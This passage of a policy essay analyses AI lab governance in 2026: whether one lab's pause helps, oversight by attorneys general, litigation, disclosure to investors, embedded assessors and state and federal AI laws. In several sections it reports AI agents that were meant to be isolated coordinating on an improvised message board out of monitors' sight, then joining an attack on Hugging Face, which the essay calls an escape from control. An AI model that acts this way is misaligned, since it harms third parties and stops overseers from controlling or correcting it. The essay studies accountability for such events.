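This disagreement also matters for a lab deciding alone. If its managers can't reliably tell when a model is safe, they may decide it is safe because the delay has become expensive. A minimum waiting period fixed in advance would protect them from that pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date. This is close to when the company must decide whether to begin pretraining.

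### Whether one lab's restraint helps

One objection to holding back alone is that it gives the lead to someone less careful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with rough numbers, arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when a competitor does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

The numbers are guesses, but they help to show what the argument depends on. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if the careful lab stays in front and *b* the chance if a competitor leads. Let *q* be the probability that a delay costs the lab its lead, and *s* the improvement in *a* from the safety work done during the delay. The delay is worthwhile when

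(1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) + *qb* > *a*, or *s* > *q*(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *q*).

With *a* = 80% and *b* = 60%, a delay that has a 10% chance of losing the lead needs to improve safety by only about 2 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, the delay needs to improve safety by 20 points, enough to make a good outcome certain. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one lab but weak against a short one.

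Whether a delay is worth the risk also depends on how much more careful the lab is than its competitors, which its leaders are likely to overestimate. If the true difference is 5 points instead of 20, a delay with even odds of losing the lead needs to improve safety by only 5 points.

A precedent can change *b*, the safety of the competitors. Amodei says that companies soon become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. He calls this a race to the top and admits that it works better for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a lab can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. If a lab can keep much of its influence without leading, losing the lead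 matters less and the case for waiting is stronger.

Safety work benefits, though it is easy to exaggerate how much. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, the 100 transferred employees gain only those days to prepare for them, not six weeks. They also gain time to improve the security and alignment of the next model before its training begins, and their transfer should slow capabilities research somewhat. The estimate of two to three days covers only the pause in pretraining, so the whole package probably delays those capabilities by longer.

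A lab can also use a delay to gather evidence. In September Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal how a powerful AI might deceive people or carry out attacks. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and a lab doesn't need to train a stronger one to study them. The summer's break-ins gave every lab something to investigate. If Anthropic published what it learned during the delay, its competitors could use the results without waiting.

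A short delay seems worthwhile for a lab in Anthropic's position, because it costs little and carries only a small risk of losing the lead. But because Anthropic can easily afford it, the delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a much longer one. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, and that it will extend the current delay if it is not satisfied by January. Publishing the standard for resuming before the deadline would let outsiders check whether the company had met it, although Anthropic would still make the decision.

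## Enforcement from outside the company

Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to resume training, and OpenAI's directors judge which of their decisions concern safety. To hold either lab to its promises, outsiders need to be able to find out what the lab is doing and to change it, but most can do only one of these.

### Attorneys general

State attorneys general have more power over OpenAI's mission than any other outsider, because a charity controls the company. They cannot supervise the mission of Anthropic, which no charity controls, in the same way. OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware, so that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies on a state law that makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits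 that do business in California. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta now monitors OpenAI under his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company's nonprofit. OpenAI must give him timely information for their regular meetings and advance notice of major changes to its control or mission. A notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and he can hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense. He can't veto a change, so he would have to persuade a court to stop one he opposed. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and sets no fines for breaking its terms.

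The rights Bonta kept are probably a stronger threat. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he waived none of his legal powers. If he found OpenAI had misled him, he could try to challenge the recapitalization itself. A court would hesitate to unwind it after investors had committed more than $100 billion, so the threat would mainly help him obtain new conditions. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him in May 2026 to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

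Bonta may also be reluctant to act against OpenAI because he wants it to stay in California. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's promise to stay in the state among his achievements, and the memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy.

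Both offices have nevertheless investigated OpenAI since the recapitalization. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reports that California confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to a public records request. The essay appeared on July 22, one day after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that investigation probably began over something else. In September, Politico reported that Bonta was also investigating the attack. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

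The investigators could answer questions that the public cannot. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. An attorney general can demand the safety committee's records and find out whether anyone had warned its members. But investigators usually keep such records confidential unless they go to court, so the public may never find out.

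Other states have to rely mainly on consumer protection law. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint investigation of user safety, data practices and child protection. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation and asking it to stop some internal hacking tests until it could show that it had them under control. The Iowa Attorney General's Office announced the letter on August 3 in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office followed with a subpoena later that month.

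The two demands conflict in one respect. The letter asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, while Alabama subpoenaed the name of everyone there who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators need witnesses, but employees may tell their managers less if they expect the state to learn their names.

Consumer protection law applies to labs that no charity controls. Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualized images its chatbot had produced, and he is building a program to oversee AI companies, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as the *OpenAI Report Card* notes. However, these officials are asking whether a company deceived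 or harmed its customers, so a lab could satisfy them completely while neglecting its promise to benefit humanity.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most direct attempt to get a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them.

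A nine-member jury took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, The Free Press Journal reports. Because he filed in August 2024, OpenAI had to show that the harm he alleged dated from before August 5, 2021, for the first claim and before August 5, 2022, for the second. The cutoff for a third claim was November 14, 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

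The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out that the verdict form covered only these deadlines. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused charitable assets or whether the recapitalized company serves its mission. OpenAI's win isn't proof that it kept its promises.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His chances look poor, because appeals courts defer to juries on questions of fact, such as when a claim arose. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* cites experts who thought a reversal unlikely for that reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Rogers said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot".

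Bonta has much more time to sue than Musk had. California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable property, long enough to cover everything since OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019. If he sued, he would have to explain why he had accepted the recapitalization, but new evidence could give him a reason to change his mind.

The trial produced a good deal of such evidence. The public knows about the safety committee's two formal requests for delay, and about Mira Murati's doubts about what Altman told her, because the court could make witnesses answer under oath. Guardians have no comparable power to find out what management has kept from them. But a trial covers only what someone has sued over, often years after the decision.

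### What investors must be told

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose who controls it, what rights each class of shares carries, which large transactions benefit its insiders and what risks it faces. It must also file its charter and its most important contracts. Because of this requirement, outsiders could read Anthropic's trust agreement in October 2026, after three years of asking. If a prospectus contains a serious falsehood or omission, investors who lose money can sue.

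The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can delay an offering until the disclosure is adequate, but it does not judge whether the company's mission is sincere or whether the people guarding it are competent. The rules also do not require a lab to disclose a public danger unless it would matter to investors. The largest dangers probably would, since a catastrophe would hurt the share price, but a weak safety committee might not.

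If a lab's prospectus says plainly that directors may sacrifice profit for the mission, shareholders who buy afterward will find it hard to argue that a delay for safety reasons cheated them. A lab that expects to make such sacrifices therefore has reason to describe them in some detail.

EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC in July to make OpenAI do this. Coalition members Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses each governance risk and what it could cost investors. They also worry about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from highly valued companies.

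Aguilar and Bracy's argument about the price of the recapitalization is weaker. They write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value, so a court or regulator might later order OpenAI to give it more shares. But Delaware hired Moelis to analyze the transaction, and Bonta's agreement relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Jennings's announcement did not include Moelis's valuation, however, so investors can't check either claim. Publishing the valuation would be an easy way to settle the point.

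The coalition's request could also backfire. Its members want the Foundation to restrain the company more, yet their letter presents the Foundation's power as a danger to shareholders. Investors who took the warning seriously would pay less for the shares, which would give OpenAI a reason to seek weaker restraints. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if the structure spoiled the listing, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI has postponed the listing until at least 2027, which leaves time to resolve this but also delays the prospectus the company must publish.

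Altman's own investments are a simpler case for disclosure. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked him for information about a proposed investment that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. Ten state attorneys general raised concerns with the SEC that month, partly because state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares through pooled funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. A prospectus would have to list OpenAI's significant transactions with companies Altman has invested in, and the Foundation's directors could use the list too.

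### Assessors inside the labs

A prospectus describes a company's structure but gives little information about how its newest model behaved in recent testing. Both large independent labs have recently let outside researchers examine this directly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

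In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

METR has less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. The law entitles the examiner to inspect the bank, and the regulator can order the bank to fix what the examiner finds. METR has access because Anthropic invited it, and it can't order Anthropic to do anything. However, METR can tell the public what it finds, while bank examiners keep most of their findings secret.

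Publication is the assessors' main power, so the terms on redaction and delay are important. Almost everything inside a lab could be called confidential, so a right to redact confidential information could let the lab remove the most important finding in a report. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow is better, provided that Anthropic is not the only judge of what is narrow. Delay can be just as damaging, because a warning about an unreleased model is most useful before its release. An assessor that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse a polite request to wait six weeks. The labs could reduce both problems by setting a maximum delay in advance and letting assessors state publicly how much the lab removed.

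Assessors might have noticed the trouble that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain reports. A researcher with an employee's access could have asked why. An assessor at OpenAI could have done so only if the agreed scope of the assessment allowed it.

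The assessors could also help mission guardians who lack staff or technical expertise. If the assessors gave OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees their unredacted reports, the guardians would get expert information that had not come through the chief executive, and the labs would reveal no secrets to competitors.

### State laws and federal bills

A lab can end outside oversight that it invited, but not oversight required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, and how the lab manages catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. Large developers must give these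 employees an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with the company's directors every quarter, so directors receive some information that managers can't filter.

SB 53 doesn't specify who should sit on a lab's board, and it lets the lab choose its own safety standards. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. At its recent revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Damage to a lab's reputation would probably cost it more than the penalty.

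Enforcing a company's own promises can lead it to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases outside the company. OpenAI faces legal penalties if it doesn't follow the new framework, so it has kept its more demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce.

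The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. The models had instructions to hack, but not to leave their test environment, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models, according to KQED. SB 53 requires labs to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report one of the most serious known escapes by AI models. After the attack, OpenAI itself urged California's governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

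New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Members of Congress have proposed going much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of them law as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place.

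| Law or proposal | Status | What it adds | Could the government block a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
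| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would change a lab's internal politics most directly. A board that wanted an early release would need the regulator's agreement, and a guardian who wanted a delay would no longer have to win the argument alone. But approval before release would do nothing about dangerous models that a lab uses internally. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could see those models because they would have a legal right of access, which METR lacks. However, most of that draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and labs now build several generations of models in that time.

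### Whether self-governance can be enough

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, concluded from the experience that labs should not govern themselves. In a 2024 essay for *The Economist*, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate. Few people are better placed to judge, but their defeat doesn't prove that better-prepared directors would also lose.

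Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, draws on a much longer history in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), citing companies that profited from tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline while other people bore the harm. He argues that shareholders often recover their investment and more from companies that never repay the damage they cause. He therefore calls it nonsense to claim, as some theorists do, that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. He compares a weakly regulated market to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. The clauses that let labs relax their safety policies when a rival is careless fit this description well.

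Strine wants companies to be strictly liable at first for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. A company's failure to understand how its AI works would be no defense. Later, the law might excuse companies that could show with reliable evidence that their systems were safer than human judgment alone. He would also let claims pass up the chain of ownership until they reached an entity able to pay, or individual investors if no entity could.

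This rule would change what investors in a frontier lab want. Today, an investor who puts $10 billion into a lab can lose no more than that, however much damage its models do. If investors could owe more, they would have strong reason to elect cautious directors and support a delay, and amoral drift would be much weaker. But they would also demand higher returns or invest less, which would immediately strain the finances of a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments. And even the richest investors could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Liability works best for accidents after which someone can still sue and the defendant can pay, so the worst dangers need rules that apply beforehand.

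Defenders of internal guardians reply that regulators are too slow and know too little. Events in 2026 give them some support. Delaware's subpoena became public more than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and regulators can only use a subpoena to find out what has already happened. Guardians can in principle see a test result and stop the model the same day. Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because labs pay so much more. Strine adds that dangerous AI will be dangerous everywhere, whichever country charters the company that releases it.

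Some of this is a reason to give regulators better staff and access, since their ignorance is not inevitable. OpenAI's guardians, despite their advantages, did not prevent the attack either. Strine discusses companies' internal governance as well as outside enforcement, and does not treat them as alternatives. He thanks David Berger, who helped design Anthropic's trust, for prompting his interest in the subject.

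A public rule can bind a lab's competitors, which no guardian can do. If a regulator held every lab to the same standard, a lab's guardians could enforce it without the lab losing its lead. They would also be the first to know when managers were trying to evade the standard, as long as the law required a lab to report serious incidents to its guardians and the regulator on the same day.
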